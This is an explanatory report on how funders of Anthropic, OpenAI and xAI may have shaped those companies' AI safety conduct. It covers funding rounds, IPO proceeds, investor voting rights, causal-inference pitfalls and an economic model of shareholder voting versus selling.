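# Investors and AI safety conduct: do funders select, enforce or erode a company's mission?

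## The question, the kinds of investor and the problem of confounding

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are American companies that have relied on outside money to build large AI models. Some of the early money at Anthropic and OpenAI came from people who feared that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Far larger sums came later from cloud companies, chip makers, state-owned funds and venture capital firms, most of which had other reasons to invest. The three companies also differ in how carefully they test and release their models. Their funders may have caused these differences in conduct, but funders and conduct would also be linked if cautious founders simply found cautious funders. Anyone who thinks of buying into an AI company to make it safer needs to know which explanation is right.

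### The companies and their safety conduct

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the oldest of the three. According to its *Our structure*, OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business.

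Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI. According to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), its founders, led by Dario Amodei, doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, which makes the Grok model, in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public that June. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the change of name in July.

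Safety conduct is what a developer does about the risks of its models: the tests it runs, what it discloses, the safeguards it adds, the releases it delays or withholds, and whether it keeps its published commitments. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that less than three months later the company released a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one about a month later. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a critical history of the main developers, calls this a governance failure.

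A company's mission statement and legal form are separate from its conduct. If a safety charter counted as safe behaviour, mission and conduct would match by definition and there would be nothing to explain. Amodei promised at the stock market debut that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems, but only later releases can show whether the company keeps that promise.

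### Who the funders are

Safety-motivated backers are donors or investors who gave concern about AI risk as a reason for funding a developer. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out where money or effort does the most good. Part of the movement ranks the dangers of advanced AI among the most pressing problems. The definition uses the stated reason because nobody can observe the real one. Musk's motives, for example, are unclear. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of models more powerful than GPT-4, and within months he had his own rival lab. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the letter was a competitive move. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Musk fearing the technology and thinking it safer in his own hands.

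Venture capital firms pool other people's money, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later at a large profit. Two such firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, hold OpenAI shares. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the 2025 reorganisation removed the cap. A funder can be more than one kind of investor. Fletcher and Khan describe OpenAI's first funders as a small, ideologically coherent group that still had a venture capitalist's outlook.

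A strategic investor buys into a developer and also sells it computing power or chips, distributes its models or competes with it. The largest are the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, known as hyperscalers. Seven technology firms agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside its public offering, and Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) describes their other ties to the company. Google and Nvidia supply the chips that run Claude, while Microsoft offers Claude to business customers through its Azure cloud. Such an investor can profit from a developer's growth even if the shares do badly, because growth means more orders for chips and data centres. Commercial dependence can also arise without investment. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply Anthropic with computing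 power, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported.

Sovereign funds are investment funds that a state owns or closely directs. The state may want more from an investment than a financial return, such as access to the technology. A single funding round can include several kinds of investor. xAI's round of January 2026 included two sovereign funds, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX of Abu Dhabi, as well as Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026).

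Public shareholders are the people and funds that buy shares on a stock exchange. Each may own very little, but together they set the share price. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. That pressure also reaches Anthropic's staff, whose combined shares were worth an estimated $232 billion at the listing.

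### What the money buys

Equity is ownership in a company, so its holder gains when the company's value rises. A voting share also gives its holder a say in choosing directors and in other shareholder matters, but equity and votes can be held separately. The seven technology firms in Anthropic's private sale received stock with the same economic rights as the public's stock but no vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly direct one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

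Votes per share can vary too. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of stock with one vote per share and another with ten. If the ten-vote shares made up a fifth of all shares, someone who held all of them and no others would have about 71% of the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held 26% of the equity when the 2025 reorganisation closed, yet it appoints every director. The amount an investor puts in is therefore a poor guide to the investor's power.

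A convertible note is a loan that can later turn into shares. Until then, the holder is a lender and normally has no shareholder's vote, although the loan agreement may set its own conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference this makes with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.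 This legal structure lets directors be cautious and gives them wide discretion over how to measure the public benefit. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both have this structure, it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

### Selection, enforcement and erosion

According to the selection claim, investors match a company's mission because investor and company chose each other, and the investor did not change the company's conduct. If the claim is right, a cautious lab would behave the same if indifferent investors replaced its backers. This sorting can continue up to a stock market listing, because investors who dislike a company's governance terms can invest elsewhere. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its governance could produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Axios' *Anthropic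 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because of the company's public benefit duty.

The enforcement claim is that investors use their rights or influence to hold a company to its safety mission. To support it, we need evidence that investors had a means of influence, such as a vote or a condition attached to funding, and that the company would otherwise have acted less safely on some occasion.

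The erosion claim is that investors, or the need for their money, weaken safety conduct. This can happen without anyone giving an order, because managers who expect to raise another round can guess what will please prospective investors. Fletcher and Khan make this argument about the two older companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that OpenAI began to optimise for what Silicon Valley rewards after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and that Amazon's billions exposed Anthropic to expectations of a return that will increasingly compete with its mission.

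Fletcher and Khan are interpreting public events, without a comparison lab that did not take the money, and one episode in their own account does not fit their interpretation well. In February 2026, after Amazon had committed $8 billion, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and lost government business as a result. Fletcher and Khan leave open whether Anthropic refused out of conviction, for marketing or as a bargaining move.

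The null claim is that investors make no difference to conduct. Selection is a version of this claim that also explains why funders and missions match. The null could also hold where they don't match, if founders keep voting control and competitors determine how fast the company moves. Gadinis, speaking to NPR, explained the delay of Mythos without reference to investors. Gadinis credited it partly to agreement between Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that can elect most of the company's board, and noted that the company felt at the time that it was leading the field.

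Even if funders only select companies and never change their conduct, they may decide which labs exist. A backer who never alters a release can still have kept a cautious company in business. Different claims can also be true at different times. For example, an early donor might enforce a mission that later shareholders erode.

### Three roles for funding

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. A mediator is a factor through which the cause produces its effect. *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that telling them apart is not always easy and depends on knowing the mechanism.

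A causal diagram helps distinguish the possibilities. It shows each factor as a point and each influence as an arrow from cause to effect. This diagram needs four points: the founders' beliefs, the company's stated mission, its funding and its safety conduct. Suppose we want to know how the mission affects conduct. We then draw an arrow from mission to conduct.

- If funding is a confounder, one arrow runs from funding to mission and another from funding to conduct. Funders who worry about AI risk persuade a young company to adopt a mission, and separately pay for or insist on better testing.
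- If funding is a mediator, the arrow between mission and funding points the other way. The mission attracts the money, and the money then improves conduct.
- If funding is a mere sign of the founders' beliefs, arrows run from those beliefs to mission, funding and conduct, and none runs from funding to conduct. Safety money then marks out the cautious companies without making them any more cautious.

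### A hypothetical example

In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, 100 have a safety mission and 100 don't, and each company has a safety score out of 100. "Safety money" comes from safety-motivated backers and "ordinary money" from everyone else. Safety money has gone to 80 of the companies with a mission and 20 of those without one.

| | Safety money | Ordinary money | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
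| Mission | 65 (80 companies) | 45 (20 companies) | 61 |
| No mission | 60 (20 companies) | 40 (80 companies) | 44 |

The mission companies average 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 45 = 61 and the rest average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44, a raw gap of 17 points. But among companies with the same kind of funding, the gap is only 5 points (65 against 60, or 45 against 40). Statisticians call this second comparison adjusting for funding.

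If the money came first and shaped both the mission and the conduct, funding is a confounder, and 5 points is the right estimate of the mission's effect. The other 12 points of the raw gap arise because mission companies more often have safety money.

Now suppose the founders wrote the mission first and it attracted the money. Adopting a mission adds 5 points directly. It also raises the chance of safety money from 20% to 80%, and since that money adds 20 points, the increase adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 points on average. The mission's full effect is 17 points, provided nothing else affects both mission and conduct. An analyst who adjusts for funding reports only 5, because holding funding (the mediator) fixed removes the 12 points that come through it. *Not always towards the null*, a paper on this error in health research, calls it overadjustment bias.

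Both explanations produce the same table, so the fall from 17 to 5 cannot show which one is true. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* makes the same point about such changes in general.

Estimating the effect of the money needs a separate comparison. If the mission came first, it confounds the link between funding and conduct. Companies with safety money average 64 and those with ordinary money 41, but the gap of 23 falls to 20 when mission is held fixed. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya that faced the same problem, explains why one calculation cannot estimate both effects. If one factor confounds the effect of a second, the second mediates the effect of the first. The analyst must therefore adjust for mission when estimating the effect of funding, but not adjust for funding when estimating the total effect of mission.

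Even those 20 points have several possible explanations. Safety-motivated backers may have raised standards (enforcement), ordinary investors may have lowered them (erosion), or safety-motivated backers may be good at spotting founders who would have been careful anyway (selection). Separating enforcement from erosion would require following companies from before they received the money to after, and ruling out selection would require knowing what the founders already intended.

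### From the example to three companies

The order of events settles a little of this for the real companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety before they had investors of their own, so those investors can't have caused their concern. OpenAI had its mission four years before Microsoft invested. But companies keep revising their policies and raising money. Money that an early mission attracted can influence the next version of a safety policy, which then affects who invests in the following round. Funding may therefore confound the effect of a revised mission on conduct, even though it mediates the effect of the original one.

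*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* distinguishes two further kinds of factor. A moderator changes the strength of an effect. Voting rights may be a moderator, if safety-motivated backers influence conduct only where they have some legal power. A collider is a factor that both the cause and the outcome influence. Membership of the leading group of AI companies is plausibly one, because ample money helps a lab stay in that group, while great caution may cause it to drop out. Comparing only the leading companies can then show a link between funding and conduct that does not exist among AI companies as a whole, or hide one that does.

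The hypothetical table also had 200 companies, with at least 20 in every cell. There are only three real companies here, and none of them both lacked a safety mission and relied on safety-motivated funders. Because that cell is empty, nobody can make the adjustment from 17 to 5 for the real cases. The evidence has to come instead from the order of events, the legal powers investors held, and particular decisions where an investor's pressure can be shown to have changed the result.

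## Who funded Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

To use the order of events as evidence, we need to know who invested in each company, when and how much. Private companies raise money in rounds, usually labeled Series A, Series B and so on, by selling new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. A "post-money" valuation includes the new money, so dividing the amount raised by it gives the fraction of the company sold. For example, $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $10 billion buys a tenth of the company.

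Many of the figures below come from company announcements or filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Others, marked "reported" in the tables, come from journalists quoting unnamed sources or from press estimates.

### Anthropic

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Anthropic (2021) also named as backers Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit; James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the $580 million Series B in April 2022, and about $500 million of it came from his companies. FTX went bankrupt that November.

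Technology companies then became the main funders. Google invested $300 million in 2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which gives the year as 2002, an obvious slip. Anthropic's prospectus does not itemise this investment. In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round, which Google joined, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon инвестира още 2,75 млрд. долара в AI стартъпа Anthropic*, a Bulgarian article relaying Bloomberg. That September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and it paid the last $2.75 billion in March 2024. Amazon invested through convertible notes and had bought $8 billion of them by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

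Sovereign funds began investing in Anthropic when its funding rounds became large. GIC of Singapore and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in the $13 billion Series F of September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. Five months later, GIC was one of the two lead investors in a $30 billion round, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists MGX of Abu Dhabi among the co-leads.

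| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Kind of investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (Series A) | $124 million | Not announced | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, McClave, Schmidt | Safety-motivated backers and other individuals |
| April 2022 (Series B) | $580 million | Not announced | Bankman-Fried (lead) | Mainly effective altruists |
| Late 2022 | $300 million (reported) | Not announced | Google | Strategic |
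| May 2023 (Series C) | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital (lead), Google | Venture capital, strategic |
| 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion in convertible notes | None set | Amazon | Strategic |
| 2024 (Series D) | Over $500 million (reported) | Not announced | Menlo Ventures | Venture capital |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed (lead) | Venture capital |
| September 2025 (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ (lead), Fidelity, Lightspeed, GIC, Qatar Investment Authority | Venture capital, asset managers, sovereign |
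| November 2025 | Up to $15 billion pledged | Not announced | Nvidia ($10 billion), Microsoft ($5 billion) | Strategic |
| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue (leads), MGX, Founders Fund, Nvidia, Microsoft | Sovereign, venture capital, strategic |
| April 2026 | Up to $40 billion pledged | Not announced | Google | Strategic |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leads), GIC, Amazon | Venture capital, sovereign, strategic |
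| November 2026 (listing) | $93.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Buyers of the public offering | Public shareholders |
| November 2026 (private placement) | $26 billion | As above | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC Partners | Strategic |

Adding up these rows would count some money twice. Quartz (2026) notes that the $65 billion Series H includes $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon. Pledges can also take years to be paid. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google committed $40 billion in April 2026, paying $10 billion immediately and making the other $30 billion conditional on milestones. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Google had invested about $23 billion over several deals, and $20 billion of the pledge was still outstanding.

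Anthropic's four priced rounds of 2025 and early 2026 varied widely in size, but each sold a similar share of the company: 5.7% in Series E ($3.5 billion ÷ $61.5 billion), 7.1% in Series F, 7.9% in Series G and 6.7% in Series H. In total, investors paid $111.5 billion for about a quarter of Anthropic, after dilution by later rounds.

### Reconciling the totals for Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing for a stock market listing on 26 October. In mid-November it still planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After strong demand, Anthropic enlarged the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83. News reports then correctly gave the proceeds as $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion, $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion, depending on what they counted.

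Part of the difference comes from the over-allotment option, or greenshoe. The banks that manage a listing (the underwriters) usually sell about 15% more shares than the basic offering contains, and they hold an option to buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. They use the option if the market price rises, but if it falls they buy the extra shares on the market instead, which supports the price. Anthropic's shares rose about 38% on their first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and the banks bought all 147 million optional shares.

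The rest of the difference comes from the private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers outside the public offering. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gives the final count.

| What the total includes | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic public offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
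| Public offering with the option | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Basic offering plus placement | 1,293 million | $107.3 billion |
| Everything | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of this went to the seven co-founders, who sold 23.6 million of their own shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* describes the whole $81.3 billion as newly issued stock, but its own breakdown gives $79.4 billion for the company's shares. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, including the option and the placement.

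The placement also included some money that investors had already pledged. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock in it, and any purchase reduced what remained of its April pledge. Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*. That amount matches its November 2025 pledge, so it may be the same money.

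Reports of the company's value also differ. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters story, explains that $1.5 trillion is the "fully diluted" figure, which includes shares that staff and others may receive later through options and similar rights. Existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

### What Anthropic buys from its investors

Several of Anthropic's investors get more business from the company than they have put into it. According to its prospectus, Anthropic must spend at least $269.4 billion in total on cloud computing with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion between them, and Microsoft had pledged up to $5 billion.

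| Investor | Money put in or pledged before the listing | Anthropic's purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $23 billion invested, $20 billion more on conditions | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Amazon | About $18 billion invested, $15 billion more on conditions | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged | $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | $161.2 billion in equipment leases |

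Anthropic's cloud contract with Amazon runs for ten years and averages $11 billion a year. At that rate, Amazon would receive cloud revenue equal to its entire $18 billion investment in about 20 months, although it has to pay for data centres and chips out of that revenue. The commitments have also grown quickly. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reported that Microsoft and Nvidia announced their pledge of up to $15 billion after Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the draft prospectus listed the Microsoft commitment as $31 billion. The public version lists it as $44.9 billion.

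Broadcom, which supplies chips, lends to Anthropic in an unusual way, by letting it defer rent instead of giving it cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent on Broadcom's equipment with notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom charges 9% a year in normal conditions and adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

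Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from sales of Claude through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports a Reuters estimate that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon and Google more than the size of their shareholdings suggests.

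Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, which is not an investor. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion, about $70.7 billion of which was due within a year of 30 September 2026.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. In December 2015 its founders announced that Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and other backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI has since put its total donations at roughly $130 million. Musk gave roughly $38 million, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Together they supplied about half of the total.

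Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had promised about $13 billion in all by early 2023. OpenAI then raised money from a wider group of investors. The venture firm Thrive Capital led a $6.6 billion round in October 2024, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led one of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Kind of investor |
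|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 onwards | $1 billion announced, about $130 million received | None (nonprofit) | Musk, Open Philanthropy and others | Donors, some of them safety-motivated |
| 2019 | $1 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Strategic |
| 2021 to 2023 | About $12 billion pledged | $29 billion in 2023 (reported) | Microsoft | Strategic |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital (lead), Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, MGX | Venture capital, strategic, sovereign |
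| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank (lead) | Technology investor |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion), SoftBank ($30 billion) | Strategic, technology investor |
| November 2026, still open | $11 billion to $15 billion (reported) | $1.25 trillion (reported) | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, a group from the United Arab Emirates | Venture capital, asset managers, others |

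Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in February at a pre-money valuation (the value before the new investment) of $730 billion, and $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Since 730 + 122 = 852, the March figure must already include February's $110 billion, and adding the two would count that money twice. Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell OpenAI computing power or chips, promised $80 billion of the $122 billion, about two thirds of OpenAI's largest round.

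The figures for OpenAI's latest round all come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November 2026 and that the round might reach $20 billion within weeks. Six days later CNBC put it at $15 billion. That is about half of what OpenAI had hoped for, and at a lower valuation. *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, from Asianet Newsable, says the company had sought as much as $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI still needs a lot of outside cash. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate at which $15 billion would cover about four months of losses.

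OpenAI also spends heavily with its investors. As part of its October 2025 reorganisation, it promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, about 19 times what Microsoft had pledged to invest.

### xAI

xAI was a for-profit company from the start and never had a donor phase. Its first large round, in May 2024, raised $6 billion from venture firms such as Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, as well as from the Saudi investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company, Kingdom Holding. A second $6 billion that December brought in state funds from Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD.

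| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Kind of investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (Series B) | $6 billion | $24 billion | Valor, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Kingdom Holding | Venture capital, asset manager, private Saudi investor |
| December 2024 (Series C) | $6 billion | About $50 billion (reported) | Earlier investors, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Nvidia, AMD | Venture capital, sovereign, strategic |
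| January to February 2026 (Series E) | $20 billion | About $230 billion (reported) | Valor, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Nvidia, Cisco, Humain ($3 billion) | Venture capital, sovereign, strategic |
| February 2026 (merger) | Exchange of shares | $250 billion for xAI, $1.25 trillion combined | SpaceX | Company that Musk controls |
| June 2026 (SpaceX listing) | $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with the option | $1.765 trillion | Buyers of SpaceX stock | Public shareholders |

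Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI as part of the $20 billion round. Nairametrics described it as a "significant minority shareholder". At xAI's valuation of $230 billion, Humain's stake was about 1.3%. SpaceX then absorbed xAI, which made up only a fifth of the combined value, so Humain's stake shrank to about a quarter of 1%. xAI's other investors also became small shareholders in a much larger rocket and satellite business. SpaceX had been valued at $800 billion the year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

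SpaceX's listing is the largest sum in the table, but it isn't an investment in xAI alone. People who bought the stock may have wanted to invest in the rockets or the satellite internet service. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes the amounts from SpaceX's prospectus. As with Anthropic's listing, the total depends on whether the over-allotment option is included. Without the option, Anthropic's listing is $81.3 billion and SpaceX's is $75 billion. With it, they are $93.5 billion and $86.25 billion. Anthropic's $107.3 billion figure isn't comparable with SpaceX's $75 billion because it includes a private placement.

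### How small the early backers' share is

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds ($124 million and $580 million). By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in all, according to the prospectus figure reported in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The early backers had therefore supplied about 0.5% of the total. The listing added $117.6 billion, which lowers their share to about 0.3% if Anthropic raised nothing else between July and November.

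The 0.5% figure is an upper bound on the safety-motivated money in those two rounds, because it includes every dollar raised in them, and some investors may have had ordinary financial reasons. Anthropic did not publish how much each of them invested. Most of the money, $500 million, came from Bankman-Fried's companies. The other early backers put in $204 million, or 0.14% of the total.

The bound could be too low if safety-motivated people invested in later rounds without being named, since the announcements of those rounds name only the larger participants. But another $1 billion from such people would raise the share only to about 1.2%.

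The calculation for OpenAI is rougher because nobody has published a total like Anthropic's $141.1 billion. Microsoft's $13 billion, the three rounds from 2024 to March 2026 and the reported $15 billion from November add up to about $197 billion. All the early donations together are less than 0.1% of that, and the $68 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy is about 0.03%. Much of the $197 billion is pledges that investors may not yet have paid, but even if only half had arrived, the early donations would be about 0.13% of the cash received.

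No figure exists for how much of xAI's funding came from safety-motivated backers. Musk is the only backer who might count as one, but his motives are disputed, and the announced rounds do not separate his money from other investors' money.

### Why a small share of the money can still matter

Early investors get far more of a company per dollar than later ones. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and its stake was still roughly 8% of the company when FTX's bankrupt estate began to sell it in 2024. In February 2026 investors paid $30 billion, about 60 times as much, for 7.9%.

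Amazon's early notes show the same effect. By October 2026 it held about $6.2 billion of notes from its 2023 and 2024 agreements, which it could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.40 a share, when the public was about to pay $83. Early venture investors also gained. According to press figures collected by Asianet Newsable, Menlo Ventures put in about $1 billion from 2023 onwards and held a stake worth $14 billion by the listing, while ICONIQ's $6 billion investment had grown to $17 billion.

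After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%, according to an amended filing reported by Asianet Newsable. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes. Amazon's financing agreement has a 12% limit, which Amazon chose not to waive. The limit probably applies to the fully diluted company, which would explain how Amazon could own 14.7% of the existing stock. At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's 1.92 billion are less than 11% of those. The seven co-founders each held about 240 million shares, together roughly 13% of the existing stock.

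Outsiders cannot calculate how much of Anthropic Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other early backers still own, because its prospectus did not name investors with less than 5% unless they were selling. The early backers bought cheaply, so they may hold well over 0.5% of the company, but each probably holds less than 5%.

Current ownership is also a poor guide to past influence. Anthropic's first two rounds were its only outside capital until Google invested in late 2022. They made up about 70% of its outside capital at the end of that year, 48% after the May 2023 round, and at most 13% by March 2024, when Amazon had paid its first $4 billion. If the early backers influenced Anthropic through its need for money, they did so mainly in its first two years, when it was hiring its first researchers and settling its legal structure. A test of the enforcement claim should therefore focus on decisions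 from 2021 and 2022.

Anthropic's later investors put in far more money than its earlier ones, when the company needed each dollar less. At the end of June 2026 it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, over 90% of all the money it had raised. With that much cash, it can refuse an investor's request. But it has promised to spend several times that amount on computing, so it may need investors again within a few years. OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, is more exposed to its next investors' demands.

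The gap between money and ownership is even wider at OpenAI. Donors supplied all of its outside capital until 2019 but received no shares, because donations to a nonprofit don't buy any. After the 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit they funded held a 26% stake and Microsoft held 27%, although Microsoft had promised about 100 times as much money as all the donors had given.

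## What theory predicts investors will do

Economists have modelled how investors can influence a company's conduct, mostly with polluting firms in mind. Their models also apply to AI companies if we treat an unsafe release like pollution, as a harm that falls mainly on people outside the company.

### How an investor can matter

Investors first decide whom to fund, which can determine which labs survive. After investing, they can vote as shareholders, and a large shareholder may get a seat on the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions.

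Investors without votes have power over a company that needs more money, because they can refuse to join the next round or set conditions for joining. Shareholders can also sell, and if enough of them do, the share price falls and the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer new investors, rises. A strategic investor may also have influence because it controls something the company needs, such as computing power. That influence comes from the supply contract, so the investor keeps it even after selling every share.

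### Voting compared with selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling in a model of many identical firms. Each firm does harm *h* to the public unless it pays a fixed cost *d* to prevent it. Prevention benefits society when *h* is greater than *d*. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 (purely selfish) and 1 (as important as their own).

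Suppose the shareholders vote on whether to pay, and one of them owns a fraction *s* of the firm. This shareholder loses *s* × *d*. Everyone else gains the avoided harm, minus the rest of the cost. The shareholder therefore votes to prevent the harm if

λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*

For a very small shareholder, *s* is close to zero, and so is the right-hand side. Any positive λ is then enough, so a majority of small shareholders who care even slightly about others will choose what is best for society.

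Large shareholders are harder to persuade because they bear more of the cost. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent about $19 million on incineration to keep a toxic substance out of the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have favoured it only if λ, the weight they put on other people's welfare, was above about 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 (in today's money) would have lost 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues call this a hypothetical calculation and have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

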